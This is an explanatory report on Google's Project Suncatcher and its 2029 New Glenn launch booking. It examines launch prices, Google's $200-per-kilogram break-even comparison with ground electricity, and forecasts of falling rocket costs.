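# Launch costs and Google's 2029 New Glenn booking for Project Suncatcher: can orbital AI computing compete with ground data centers?

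## What Google booked

Project Suncatcher, which Google announced in November 2025, is a research project on running artificial intelligence in orbit. Google proposes to put its own AI chips on solar-powered satellites, fly the satellites close together and connect them with lasers, so that the group works like a data center on the ground. On 19 November 2026, Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, said that Google had booked a New Glenn rocket for the project, to fly in the first quarter of 2029.

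Much of the idea's appeal comes from the strain on electricity supplies. California Insider reports that AI developers have run into obstacles building data centers on the ground, and that the U.S. Department of Energy expects electricity demand to double by 2050. A satellite needs no grid connection, land or cooling water, but launching it is expensive. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues acknowledge in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), Google's technical paper on the project, that high launch costs have so far blocked plans to harvest solar power in space on a large scale.

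### The agreement

Blue Origin calls the deal a "launch services agreement", meaning that Google buys the flight while Blue Origin keeps and operates the rocket. The Express Tribune's *Google picks Bezos' Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites in 2029* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the mission as Google's first heavy-lift flight dedicated to Suncatcher. A heavy-lift rocket can carry roughly 20 to 50 metric tons to low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground. New Glenn will take several satellites to a sun-synchronous orbit. Each will have about as much computing capacity as one data center rack (a cabinet of servers), provided by tensor processing units (TPUs), the chips Google designs for AI work.

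A current AI rack draws roughly 100 kW or more. The press reports give no power figure for the satellites, but if each one matches such a rack, it would need about 245 square meters of solar panel, a little less than a tennis court. This estimate uses the roughly 1.36 kW of sunlight per square meter in orbit and assumes that the panels turn to face the sun and convert 30% of it into electricity. Each satellite would also need radiators to shed heat. The cargo would be tiny as a data center, since ten such satellites would draw only about 1 MW. *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Beals, 2025) describes eventual "gigawatt-scale constellations", which would require 10,000 satellites per gigawatt at 100 kW each.

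Blue Origin did not disclose the number of satellites or the value of the deal, according to EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (2026), and the press reports don't give the satellites' mass. Nobody outside the two companies can therefore calculate what Google is paying per kilogram or to launch each satellite's rack, and any estimate has to start from what New Glenn flights generally sell for.

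Google presents the flight as research. In *We're partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch* (2026), Travis Beals, who directs Suncatcher, calls it "our long-term moonshot to scale AI infrastructure in space". Moonshot is Google's word for an ambitious project with a distant goal and many unknowns. When Beals introduced Suncatcher in 2025, he compared it with Google's quantum computer, which the company had begun a decade before, and its self-driving cars, which it had envisioned more than 15 years before. A customer planning that far ahead may accept a launch price too high for any commercial data center. The booking is therefore good evidence that Google wants to test larger satellites in orbit, but weak evidence that it expects the 2029 flight to pay for itself. By contrast, Amazon bought 120 New Glenn launches two weeks after the Google deal to build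 and maintain Leo, its satellite internet network, as Wall reports in *Rocket megadeal* (2026).

### The design and its orbit

Large AI models run on many chips at once, and those chips must exchange data very fast. In Google's ground data centers, each chip has connections of hundreds of gigabits per second. The laser links that satellite builders can buy today carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that each link between satellites needs about 10 terabits per second, at least a hundred times more.

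Google's team proposes to reach that rate with the kind of optical equipment that ground data centers already use. This equipment needs hundreds of microwatts of light at the receiver, compared with about 1 microwatt for an ordinary long-range link. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so the power received falls with the square of the distance. The satellites would therefore fly close together, since a receiver at a tenth of the distance gets a hundred times the light. At very short range, two satellites can also exchange several beams side by side. In a laboratory bench test, the team sent 800 gigabits per second each way across a short gap with a single pair of transceivers.

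The paper's illustrative cluster has 81 satellites within a radius of 1 km, at a mean altitude of 650 km, with roughly 100 to 200 m between neighbors. No existing constellation flies in such a tight formation. Other designers have proposed single giant stations, which have less need for fast links between spacecraft, but humans or robots would have to assemble them in space. Google can launch its satellites one rocketload at a time. The 2029 cargo could be part of a cluster like the paper's, although the press reports do not say whether its satellites will fly in formation.

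Much of the economic argument depends on the choice of orbit. A satellite in an ordinary low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half and typically spends a good part of each lap in the Earth's shadow. A sun-synchronous orbit passes near the poles, and its plane turns once a year, so it keeps roughly the same angle to the Sun in every season. The gravity of the Earth's equatorial bulge turns the plane, so no fuel is needed. In a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, the satellite follows the line between day and night, which keeps its panels in sunlight almost all the time. The reports of the 2029 flight mention only a sun-synchronous orbit, but The Express Tribune adds that it will provide near-continuous sunlight, which suggests the dawn-dusk orbit described in Google's paper.

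A panel there receives up to eight times as much solar energy in a year as a panel at mid-latitude on the ground. A rough calculation, not from the paper, supports this factor. Sunlight of 1.36 kW per square meter over the 8,766 hours of a year comes to about 11,900 kWh. An eighth of that is about 1,490 kWh, an ordinary yearly total for a mid-latitude site after losses to night, cloud and low sun. Steady sunlight also reduces the need for batteries, which are heavy. One drawback of the orbit is that signals take longer to reach some places on the ground. The factor of eight applies to sunlight, not to cost, because a company on the ground can make up for weaker sun by installing more panels or buying power from the grid.

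### Launch price, launch cost and a dedicated flight

Launch cost is what a launch company spends to fly a rocket, but writers on this subject often also use the term for the launch price, which is what a customer pays. The difference is the company's margin, which can be large. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give an example for Starship, the very large rocket SpaceX is developing. If a flight cost SpaceX $60 per kilogram and SpaceX kept 75% of the price as margin, customers would pay a little under $250 per kilogram.

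As a customer, Google pays the full launch price, but the companies that sell launches could put up their own satellites at cost. Some of them have plans for orbital data centers. Blue Origin has filed an application for one with 51,600 satellites, according to Bisnow's *Jeff Bezos' Blue Origin Wants To Launch A 51,600-Satellite Data Center*, and SpaceX is exploring the same business. An orbital data center might therefore make sense for a rocket company some years before it does for Google.

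Rockets are usually compared by price per kilogram, which is the launch price divided by the mass carried to orbit. Google's paper sets a target of about $200 per kilogram. The figure depends heavily on the orbit. The current version of New Glenn can carry 45 metric tons to low Earth orbit but only 13 to geostationary transfer orbit, the elongated path many communications satellites take to a much higher orbit, according to the Luxembourg Space Agency's company profile *Blue Origin*. For the same launch price, each kilogram sent to transfer orbit costs about three and a half times as much. Google's orbit is a low one, but New Glenn will carry less than 45 tons there because a rocket bound for it flies toward a pole and doesn't get the speed boost from the Earth's eastward spin.

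Price per kilogram depends just as much on how full the rocket is. On a shared launch, each customer pays for its portion of the mass or room and accepts a date and an orbit that suit the group. On a dedicated launch, one customer buys the whole flight and chooses both. Blue Origin has to prepare the rocket, occupy the launch pad and use up a second stage whether the satellites weigh 10 tons or 40, and it cannot sell the empty room to anyone else. The customer therefore pays for the whole flight even if the rocket is partly empty, and the price per kilogram triples if a rocket that could carry 45 tons leaves with 15.

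A buyer can avoid that loss by finding other customers to share the rocket. On 25 November 2026 Blue Origin announced two dedicated New Glenn launches for EnduroSat, a satellite company that has reserved both for its own customers. Blue Origin has a single buyer for each launch, but several of EnduroSat's customers may share it.

A dedicated flight makes technical sense for Google because the satellites in a cluster have to travel in closely matched orbits, and they need a specific dawn-dusk orbit. A shared flight would release them in whatever orbit its customers had agreed on. But with a dedicated flight, Google's price per kilogram will depend on how many satellites it can build by 2029 and how tightly they pack. Satellites with large panels and radiators can fill a rocket's payload space well before they reach its weight limit.

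### From the 2025 announcement to the 2029 flight

Google published its paper on 4 November 2025 and on the same day announced a first step in space, a "learning mission" with Planet, an American satellite operator, to launch two prototypes by early 2027. Planet agreed to build and operate them. De Selding's *Dazzled by the vision of 1000s of satellites for orbital data centers* reports that they are small demonstration satellites on Planet's new Owl platform, with extended solar arrays, and that Planet acknowledges the technology is still years away. They will test how Google's models and TPUs work in orbit and whether satellites can share AI tasks over a laser link.

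In May 2026 Google confirmed that it had discussed later launches with SpaceX and other providers. Particle News, citing the Wall Street Journal, described the talks as preliminary and nonexclusive, with no contract yet. SpaceX was then promoting orbital computing to its investors. Blue Origin had an explosion at its launch pad that month but still won the first heavy-lift flight. Because the SpaceX talks were nonexclusive, the New Glenn contract does not rule out a later one with SpaceX.

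SpaceX launched the first Suncatcher prototype in October 2026. Google and Planet made contact with it and said it was operating as expected. The laser link between satellites can't be tested until the two-satellite test in 2027. EconoTimes notes that Blue Origin did not explain how the Planet mission relates to the 2029 flight. Most likely, the prototypes test the parts and the New Glenn flight tests satellites of a useful size. If so, Google will have about two years to use what it learns from two small satellites to build several that each do the work of a rack.

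The 2029 flight also comes before Google expects launch prices to reach its target of $200 per kilogram, which it forecasts by the mid-2030s. Unless prices fall faster than that, Google will pay more than its target to launch these satellites.

The booking alone doesn't settle whether orbital computing can compete with ground data centers on cost, and the other evidence varies widely in quality. Google has calculated a target launch price and forecast when it will be reached. Market prices in 2026 show how far away that target is, and the flight records of New Glenn and Starship show whether rockets are being launched and reused often enough for prices to fall. The total cost also depends on the price of the satellites, which independent cost models try to estimate, and on whether the chips survive in orbit, which radiation tests and the satellite launched in October can help determine. Executives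 and outside experts have also given their opinions, though many of the executives are selling rockets or computing.

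## Google's $200 per kilogram calculation

Google's target comes from a short comparison in its 2025 paper. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compared the yearly cost of launching enough satellite to supply one kilowatt of electricity with the yearly cost of powering one kilowatt of computers in a ground data center. At a launch price of $200 per kilogram, the two were roughly equal.

Google's team assumed the price of $200 per kilogram rather than deriving it. SpaceX and others often cite that price as the point where launch could stop being the main cost limit on ambitious space projects, and the team wanted to see what it would mean for computing.

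### The Starlink example

Google's team calls its measure the launched power price:

launched power price = price per kilogram × satellite mass ÷ (power × years of service)

The result is in dollars per kilowatt per year. It rises with the satellite's weight and falls if the satellite supplies more power or lasts longer.

The main example is the Starlink v2 mini, a SpaceX internet satellite. Google's team chose Starlink as the best available stand-in because it is the largest constellation in orbit. The lighter, optimized version of the v2 mini weighs 575 kg, and the team assumes it operates for five years.

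SpaceX does not publish the satellite's power, so Google's team estimated it from the size of the solar panels. Outside analysts, some working from the satellite's brightness, put the panel area at about 105 square meters. At 1.361 kW of sunlight per square meter, with solar cells that cover 90% of the panel and turn 22% of the light into electricity, the output is 105 × 1.361 × 0.90 × 0.22, or about 28 kW.

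The team used $3,600 per kilogram as today's launch price, its figure for a reusable Falcon 9, the rocket that carries the Starlinks. At that price, one satellite costs $2.07 million to launch, for a launched power price of about $14,700 per kilowatt per year. At $200 per kilogram, the launch costs $115,000 and the launched power price drops to about $810. At $300 per kilogram, the launched power price is about $1,200.

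These figures are easier to judge as electricity prices, though Google's paper does not convert them. One kilowatt supplied all year is 8,760 kWh, so launch alone adds about $1.68 per kilowatt-hour at a launch price of $3,600 per kilogram, and about 9 cents at $200.

### The ground side and the break-even price

Google's team used electricity prices of 6 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour for American data centers that can run AI. That range comes from a blog post by Nlyte, a data center software company, which is not an especially strong source. A data center also buys more electricity than its computers use, because cooling and power conversion consume some. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness, the facility's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. Google's team used values from 1.09 to 1.4.

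The cheapest case is then $0.06 × 8,760 × 1.09, or about $570 per kilowatt per year. The most expensive is $0.25 × 8,760 × 1.4, or a little over $3,000. The Starlink figures of $810 and $1,200 fall in the lower part of this range, which is Google's only basis for calling the costs comparable.

Turning the formula around gives the launch price that exactly matches a given power bill:

break-even price per kilogram = yearly ground power cost × power × years of service ÷ satellite mass

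Google did not publish this calculation, but it did provide the inputs. For the Starlink v2 mini, an electricity cost on the ground of $570 gives 570 × 28 × 5 ÷ 575, or about $140 per kilogram. A cost of $3,000 gives about $730. The break-even price therefore varies by a factor of five with the ground electricity cost alone, and $200 is near the low end of that range.

In an efficient data center with an overhead factor of 1.09, each extra cent per kilowatt-hour raises the break-even launch price by about $23 per kilogram. A launch price of $200 matches electricity at about 8.6 cents. The break-even price is $140 at 6 cents and $280 at 12 cents. The top of the range is less realistic because it combines the highest electricity price with the least efficient building, and a company paying 25 cents would have a strong incentive to build an efficient one. With the lower overhead, its break-even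 price would be about $580. Data center companies also tend to seek sites with cheap power, so the lower half of the range probably matters more.

Two simplifications make the orbital side look cheaper than it would be. Google's team divides the launch price evenly over five years, but a buyer pays for the launch up front and for electricity monthly. If the buyer borrows at 10% and repays in five equal yearly installments, the $810 becomes about $1,070, and the break-even range falls to roughly $105 to $555 per kilogram. If the satellite lasted four years instead of five, the yearly cost would rise by another quarter.

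The other simplification is that the two figures measure power at different points. The ground figure is the cost per kilowatt that reaches the computers, including overhead, while the orbital figure is the cost per kilowatt at the solar panels. A satellite also needs some of that power for its lasers, thrusters and cooling pumps. If these used a tenth of the output, the $810 would become $900. Both corrections lower the break-even price, but neither is large enough to overturn Google's result.

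### What an AI satellite would weigh

The choice of satellite makes a much bigger difference. Google's team repeated the calculation for three other satellites. The table adds the mass per kilowatt and the break-even range, both derived from the team's inputs.

| Satellite | Mass (kg) | Power (kW) | Years of service | Mass per kilowatt (kg/kW) | Launched power price at $3,600/kg | Launched power price at $200/kg | Break-even price per kg |
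|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink v2 mini | 575 | 28 (estimated) | 5 | 21 | $14,700 | $810 | $140–730 |
| Starlink v1 | 260 | 7 (estimated) | 5 | 37 | $26,600 | $1,470 | $77–404 |
| OneWeb | 150 | 0.8 | 5 | 188 | $135,800 | $7,500 | $15–80 |
| Iridium NEXT | 860 | 2 | 12.5 | 430 | $124,600 | $6,900 | $17–87 |

At $200 per kilogram, launching a kilowatt on OneWeb's satellites costs nine times as much as on the newer Starlinks, and more than twice as much as the most expensive ground power. Google's team attributes the spread at least partly to what each operator designed its satellites to do. OneWeb and Iridium relay communications with 2 kW or less per satellite. Their designers had no reason to add more solar panels, so the mass of the body, antennas and fuel is divided among very few kilowatts. Iridium has by far the most mass per kilowatt, but its long service life brings its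 yearly cost slightly below OneWeb's.

Nobody would design an AI satellite like OneWeb's, so the top of this range is a poor guide to Suncatcher. It is less clear whether an AI satellite could be as light for its power as a Starlink. Most Starlinks are in the Earth's shadow for about a third of each orbit, and in sunlight they use part of their panels' output to charge batteries, so their equipment runs on much less than 28 kW on average. A computing satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit would use nearly the full output all the time. It could use smaller batteries, but it would also have to carry the chips and get rid of all their heat.

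In a vacuum, a satellite can shed that heat only by radiating it from large panels. *The $200/kg Threshold* (2026), an independent analysis of orbital data centers, estimates the mass of each part of a 100 MW facility. In its middle design, the radiators run at 77°C and need about 2 square meters of area and 8 kg of mass per kilowatt. A satellite with 28 kW of computers would need 56 square meters of radiator weighing about 224 kg, nearly 40% of the mass of a Starlink v2 mini.

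With everything included, the middle design weighs 41 kg per kilowatt of computing, about twice Google's Starlink figure. The light design weighs 21 kg per kilowatt and the heavy one 78 kg. At $200 per kilogram and five years of service, launching the middle design costs about $1,660 per kilowatt per year. Google's formula then gives a break-even launch price of about $70 to $360 per kilogram.

The consultancy BCG's (2026) estimate is closer to Google's. It says launching 1 GW of computing would cost roughly $30 billion at $1,500 per kilogram, which implies 20 kg per kilowatt. All these estimates are for satellites that nobody has built. The satellites on Google's New Glenn flight could provide an actual figure if Google publishes their mass and power. A 100 kW satellite would weigh about 2 tons at the Starlink ratio and about 4 tons at the middle estimate.

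### What the comparison leaves out

Google's calculation compares only launch and electricity costs. It leaves out chips because a company has to buy them wherever it puts them, and infrastructure and buildings on the ground because they are "distinct from power". It also leaves out the cost of building the satellites. Google's team says this is not a comprehensive study of economic feasibility and that a strict comparison would need more precise costs for satellite design.

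The argument about chips is fairly sound. If Google used the same TPUs in orbit and on the ground, their price would cancel out of the comparison, even though it is the largest cost. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) cites a May 2026 finding by Epoch AI, a research organization, that servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning a 1 GW AI data center. With a cost this large, even a small difference between space and ground matters. Technicians can replace failed chips on the ground, but Google's team suggests that the simplest solution in orbit is to launch spares.

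By a rough calculation, spares might cost more than half as much as launch. JLL, a property company whose figures *The $200/kg Threshold* uses, puts AI hardware and networking at up to $25 million per megawatt, or $25,000 per kilowatt. At that price, spares of 10% would add $2,500 per kilowatt, or $500 a year over five years, compared with $810 for launch. This doesn't include the cost of launching the spares.

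The argument about infrastructure is much weaker. When a data center pays 8 cents for a kilowatt-hour, the price covers the power station, the fuel, the grid and the utility's profit. A satellite gets its power from solar panels, but Google's calculation includes only the cost of launching them, not of building them. It also leaves out the cost of building the radiators and the satellite's body. *To Boldly Go*, an analysis by the chip and data center research firm SemiAnalysis, treats radiators and solar arrays as major costs that must fall considerably, along with launch costs, before data centers in space make sense.

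Leaving out the ground building, by contrast, favors the data center, because a satellite doesn't need one. JLL puts the average building at $11.3 million per megawatt, including power distribution and cooling but not land or computers. *The $200/kg Threshold* assumes $8 million per megawatt for the orbital equivalent, which is everything on the spacecraft except the computers. No industry benchmark exists for that figure, but if it is right, the satellite is cheaper to build than the data center.

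The satellite wears out much sooner, though. Over five years, its cost of $8 million per megawatt comes to $1,600 per kilowatt per year. The building costs $565 per kilowatt per year if it lasts 20 years, a lifetime assumed here for illustration. If launch and ground electricity both cost $810, as in Google's comparison at $200 per kilogram, adding construction brings the total to $2,410 in orbit and $1,375 on the ground. Even if the building lasted only ten years, the ground would still be cheaper by $470.

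For the two omissions to cancel out, assuming a 20-year building, a 28 kW satellite could cost no more than about $79,000 without its chips. That is less than $140 per kilogram, far below what satellites cost today. Leaving out both construction costs therefore favors orbit by more than the entire launch cost at $200 per kilogram. This is one reason models that include construction arrive at lower break-even launch prices. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, for example, suggests that orbital data centers could become competitive at around $100 per kilogram.

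Google's comparison can still show whether launch costs alone rule the idea out. At $3,600 per kilogram they do, because launching a Starlink-like satellite costs almost five times as much per year as even the most expensive ground power, and no plausible saving on buildings could make up the difference. At $200 per kilogram they no longer do. *The $200/kg Threshold* reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. In its middle design, launch costs as much as building the spacecraft's systems when the launch price is $193 per kilogram, and less below that price. This figure is close to Google's partly by luck, since the light design gives $376 and the heavy one $103.

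### How $200 became a threshold for total cost

Many news reports turned this limited result into a claim about the whole cost of a data center. On the day of the announcement, Albergotti (2025) wrote in *Google wants to build solar-powered data centers — in space* that at about $200 per kilogram, a data center in orbit would be "on par with a terrestrial one" in cost per kilowatt. Google's team had also compared costs per kilowatt, but only for launch and electricity, not for complete data centers. TechRepublic's *Google Aims to Power AI Data Centers from Space* likewise said that running data centers in orbit could one day cost about the same as on Earth.

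In the rough example above, with a 20-year building, orbit costs about $1,000 more per kilowatt per year at $200 per kilogram, though a reader of either article would expect equal costs at that price. The example doesn't include spare chips, financing or links to the ground.

Other reports treated $200 per kilogram as a threshold that launch prices must fall below. SavvyMonk's newsletter article *The Race to Put AI Data Centers in Space Is Getting Ridiculous* (2026) says Google acknowledges in its own research that orbital data centers won't be cost-competitive until then. Scientific American's *Data Centers in Space Aren’t as Wild as They Sound* reported that launch would have to get below that price for the Suncatcher team's vision "to make sense", and Michigan Public (2026) reported that data centers in space would only "begin to make sense" at that point. Michigan Public's wording is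 the most careful of the three because it doesn't claim that orbit would be competitive at $200. But Google's calculation doesn't support a firm cutoff at $200. Counting only launch and electricity, an orbital data center launched at about $350 per kilogram would break even with an efficient ground data center paying 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Including the other costs may well bring the necessary price below $200, but showing that would require a fuller model.

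Google's own announcement may have encouraged the confusion. Beals wrote that at this price "launching and operating" a data center in orbit might cost about as much as the energy for one on the ground. That goes further than the paper supports, because its calculation leaves out the cost of operating the satellites. Still, Beals specified that the ground figure was for energy, so a careful reader could see that the comparison was partial. TaiyangNews' *Google’s Attempt To Catch Solar Energy In Space For AI*, for instance, correctly described the $570 to $3,000 as what American data centers spend on power.

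Google has not withdrawn or replaced the estimate in 2026. *The $200/kg Threshold* reports that Google's team revised the paper in June, and that the new version still compares launch with electricity and has prices reaching $200 in the mid-2030s. The Information's *Google Energy Chief* reports that Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data center energy, warned that computing in orbit might be as much as 100 times more expensive than on the ground. Corio was talking about data centers as a whole, so the remark does not revise the $200 figure.

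## Google's forecast of falling launch prices

No launch company sells a flight for $200 per kilogram, so Google's comparison with ground electricity matters only if prices fall a long way. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that launch prices could reach $200 per kilogram or less by the mid-2030s. They base this on the trend in SpaceX's past prices and an estimate of what it would cost SpaceX to fly Starship. They say the result shows what "the underlying economics could theoretically support" and is not meant to predict the actual price.

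### The learning curve

In many industries, the price of a product falls by roughly the same percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. That percentage is the learning rate. The pattern is called Wright's law after Theodore Wright, who described it in 1936 in a study of airplane costs. Google's team applies it to SpaceX, using the total mass the company has launched as the measure of output:

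price per kilogram = starting price × (total mass launched ÷ starting mass)^−b

The exponent b comes from the learning rate through the formula 2^−b = 1 − learning rate. At a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32, and each doubling multiplies the price by 0.8.

SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, cost customers at least $30,000 per kilogram, adjusted for inflation. By the time Falcon Heavy arrived, the price had dropped to about $1,800, and SpaceX had launched some 400 tons in fewer than 100 successful flights. Google's team finds a learning rate of about 20% in this history and starts its forecast from Falcon Heavy's arrival.

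If the price falls 20% each time the total mass launched doubles, cutting it from $1,800 to $200, a ninth of the starting price, takes about 9.8 doublings. The total mass would then be about 920 times as large, or 368,000 tons, which Google's team rounds to 370,000. If each Starship carries 200 tons, SpaceX would need about 1,800 flights, or 180 a year for ten years. The team also gives a less optimistic case, in which SpaceX launches 104,000 tons and the price falls to $300.

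The mid-2030s date therefore depends on how often SpaceX flies. The curve relates price to mass launched, and the year comes from spreading 1,800 flights over a decade. If SpaceX took 20 years to make those flights, the same curve would give $200 in the mid-2040s.

About 4,900 tons reached orbit worldwide in 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *space cargo costs set to plummet*, and SpaceX launched roughly 80% of it, or 3,900 tons. For Google's forecast to hold, SpaceX alone would have to launch an average of 37,000 tons a year between 2026 and 2035, which means increasing its traffic by about 40% every year. Worldwide traffic has grown by 31% a year since 2020. If SpaceX grew at that rate, it would launch a total of about 230,000 tons by 2035, and Google's curve would give a price of around $230, so the shortfall in traffic would change the forecast only slightly.

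### How much depends on the learning rate and the starting point

Google's team reports that other reasonable choices of data give learning rates of 18 to 24%. The required mass varies greatly even within this range, as the table shows by applying the formula above to both ends. Only the two 20% cases come from Google's paper.

| Learning rate | Target price per kg | Doublings needed | Additional mass (tons) | Starship flights at 200 tons | Flights a year for ten years |
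|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | $200 | 11.1 | 860,000 | 4,300 | 430 |
| 20% | $200 | 9.8 | 370,000 | 1,800 | 180 |
| 20% | $300 | 8.0 | 104,000 | 520 | 52 |
| 24% | $200 | 8.0 | 102,000 | 510 | 51 |

Uncertainty about the learning rate makes a large difference to when SpaceX would reach a given price, but a much smaller difference to the eventual price. If SpaceX did launch 370,000 tons, the price would be about $255 at a learning rate of 18% and $120 at 24%.

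The curve's starting point is a bigger problem, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues stress that the required mass is "highly sensitive" to it. The curve starts at 400 tons launched, with Falcon Heavy, which first flew in 2018. SpaceX launched almost ten times that mass in 2025 alone. Adding only the 2025 total, and ignoring everything launched in between, brings the cumulative mass to 4,300 tons, or 3.4 doublings. On Google's curve, the price should already be below about $840 per kilogram. Google puts the current Falcon 9 price at $3,600 per kilogram, and SpaceX has been raising its prices.

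If the lowest price were still $1,800 per kilogram after 4,300 tons, the curve would have to restart from that point, and reaching $200 would take nearly 4 million tons, or about 20,000 Starship flights. *Breaking Down the Orbital Launch Market* (Zou and Burch, 2026) reports a lower price of roughly $1,400 per kilogram for Falcon Heavy, taken from the stock market prospectus that SpaceX filed in 2026. Starting from $1,400 and 400 tons, SpaceX would need only about 170,000 tons to reach $200.

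Google's team defends its choice by arguing that a new rocket's introductory price probably reflects the underlying economics, whereas later prices also depend on competition. This is reasonable, since SpaceX may well have kept cutting its costs after 2018 without passing the savings on. But the curve can then be badly wrong about what customers pay for many years at a time. The team's chart also can't show a price increase, because it plots the lowest price SpaceX has achieved so far.

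### Whether the trend has a cause

A learning curve summarizes past prices without explaining them. To support its forecast, Google's team cites shipbuilding and aerospace, which have sustained high learning rates, and solar panels, whose learning rate has stayed at about 20% for more than 40 years.

The best independent support for Google's 20% rate comes from the economists Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*. Using data on 4,405 launches between 1960 and 2025, from all the major spacefaring nations, they found that the average cost per kilogram fell by 21.2% with each doubling of cumulative payload, slightly faster than the 20.2% for solar panels. Because their rate is so close to Google's and comes from a much larger dataset, the 20% is unlikely to be an accident of SpaceX's short history. However, they estimated what each rocket cost to manufacture, excluding development,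 while Google used prices.

Terzi and Nicoli also found that within a single family of rockets, cost fell by only about 6% per doubling, or 8% since the end of the Cold War. Over the past three decades, most of the decline in average cost came from customers moving to cheaper rockets. Google's data show the same pattern on a small scale, with abrupt drops when Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy arrived. At 8% per doubling, going from $1,800 to $200 would take 26 doublings and more than 30 billion tons. Google's forecast therefore depends on a new rocket that is much cheaper than the last one, because flying existing rockets more often will not lower prices enough.

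The similar percentages make the comparison with solar panels look stronger than it is. Solar panel prices fell by more (99.8% between 1975 and 2023, compared with 85.3% for launch) because solar production expanded far more. Many manufacturers also compete to sell nearly identical panels, so a company that cuts its costs usually has to cut its price. SpaceX is under much less pressure to lower its prices when its costs fall.

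Terzi and Nicoli forecast a slower decline than Google does. In their central case, payload to orbit grows by about 13% a year, and the average cost falls from $3,868 per kilogram in 2025 to $1,600 in 2030 and $300 in 2040. If the cost falls by the same percentage each year after 2030, it is about $700 in 2035 and reaches $200 around 2042. In their most cautious scenario, the cost falls by 75% by 2040, to a little under $1,000.

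They regard these figures as conservative. When they used data up to 2015 to forecast the following ten years, the method tended to underestimate the decline. They also think Starship could cost around $1,000 per kilogram as soon as it enters service. But their forecast figures are averages over all the world's rockets, while Google needs only one cheap rocket, so the two forecasts differ partly because they measure different things.

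### What Starship might cost to fly

Google's second method supplies the cause that the learning curve lacks. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimated SpaceX's launch cost for Starship 4, a planned version of the rocket, from its published dimensions, payload and number of engines. They took refurbishment costs and failure rates from Falcon 9. The most important variable is reuse, which spreads the cost of building the rocket over many flights:

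launch cost per kilogram ≈ building cost ÷ number of flights + refurbishment + fuel

The team estimates that launch costs about $460 per kilogram if the rocket is not reused. Fuel accounts for roughly $8 of this, so the rocket must cost around $450 per kilogram of payload, or $90 million if it carries 200 tons. Spread over ten flights, the cost of building it drops to $45 per kilogram. Fuel, refurbishment and occasional losses bring the total to the team's figure of about $60. With 100 flights, which is SpaceX's target, the total is about $15, and it can never drop below the $8 for fuel.

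Most of the savings from reusing a rocket come early. Flying each rocket ten times saves $400 per kilogram compared with flying it once, and extending that to 100 flights saves only another $45. Google's forecast therefore doesn't depend on SpaceX reaching its target of 100 flights per rocket.

The price Google would pay also depends on SpaceX's margin. The team calculates it only for the case already mentioned, a launch cost of $60/kg and a 75% margin. The table extends the calculation to the team's other cost estimates and to a 50% margin.

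| Starship case | Launch cost per kg | Launch price per kg at a 50% margin | Launch price per kg at a 75% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reuse | $460 | $920 | $1,840 |
| 10 flights | $60 | $120 | $240 |
| 100 flights, refurbishment at 15% of vehicle cost | $38 | $76 | $152 |
| 100 flights, refurbishment at about 1% | $15 | $30 | $60 |

The highest estimate the team found for SpaceX's margin is 75%. Even at that margin, flying each rocket ten times would bring the price close to the $200 target, and with the same number of flights, a 70% margin would meet it exactly. On these figures, SpaceX could make a large profit and still sell launches at a price that suits Google.

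The refurbishment figures are more doubtful. Google's team assumed that refurbishing a Starship between flights costs about 1% of what it costs to build, as for Falcon 9, and tested 15% as a pessimistic case. But Starship's upper stage has to survive reentry from orbit, whereas the parts of Falcon 9 that SpaceX reuses never reach orbital speed. The $38 per kilogram given for the 15% case is also hard to reproduce. If the rocket costs $450 per kilogram of payload to build, refurbishment alone would be $68 per kilogram, and the total would be about $80. With only ten flights per rocket, the total would be about $120, and the price at a 75% margin would be $480.

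The estimate may also leave out some of the cost of running a launch company. Zou and Burch list launch site operations, facilities and insurance among a supplier's costs, and Google's team mentions none of them. How much they add per kilogram depends on how often the rocket flies. For example, $1 billion a year in fixed costs would add about $28 per kilogram if the rocket flew 180 times a year carrying 200 tons each time, and $100 if it flew 50 times.

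Most of the inputs come from SpaceX or its chief executive, Elon Musk, so the estimate depends heavily on one company's plans. Zou and Burch report that SpaceX said in its prospectus that Starship could cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99% from a historical average of about $18,500 per kilogram, which implies $185 or less. This apparently similar figure adds little to Google's case because it is another target from the same company. Google's team replies that it used the published specifications of the current Raptor 3 engine and ignored claims about later ones. It also acknowledges that Falcon 9 may be a poor guide to Starship and promises to update the estimate.

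Both methods would fail if Starship turned out to be expensive to reuse, so they are less independent than they look. The learning curve depends on Starship because Falcon rockets don't have room for so much cargo. The cost estimate depends on frequent flights, because without them SpaceX would have little use for a rocket that can fly ten or 100 times.

### Whether competition will lower prices

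If Starship does become cheap to fly, SpaceX would still have to decide how much of the saving to pass on to customers. Starburst's *Launch after launch* reports that in the rideshare market, where small satellites share a rocket, SpaceX raised its rate by $2,000 per kilogram, or 40%, between 2021 and 2026, even though reuse had made its flights cheaper to operate. Starburst, a consultancy, attributes this partly to SpaceX's control of most of the supply.

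Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect competition to lower launch prices. They describe SpaceX as a near-monopoly whose margins will probably shrink as companies such as Blue Origin and Rocket Lab enter the market. Launch executives used to agree, saying at a conference in March 2025 that they expected competition and innovation to keep bringing prices down, according to Via Satellite's *Launchers Work to Ramp Up Cadence to Capitalize on Surging Demand*.

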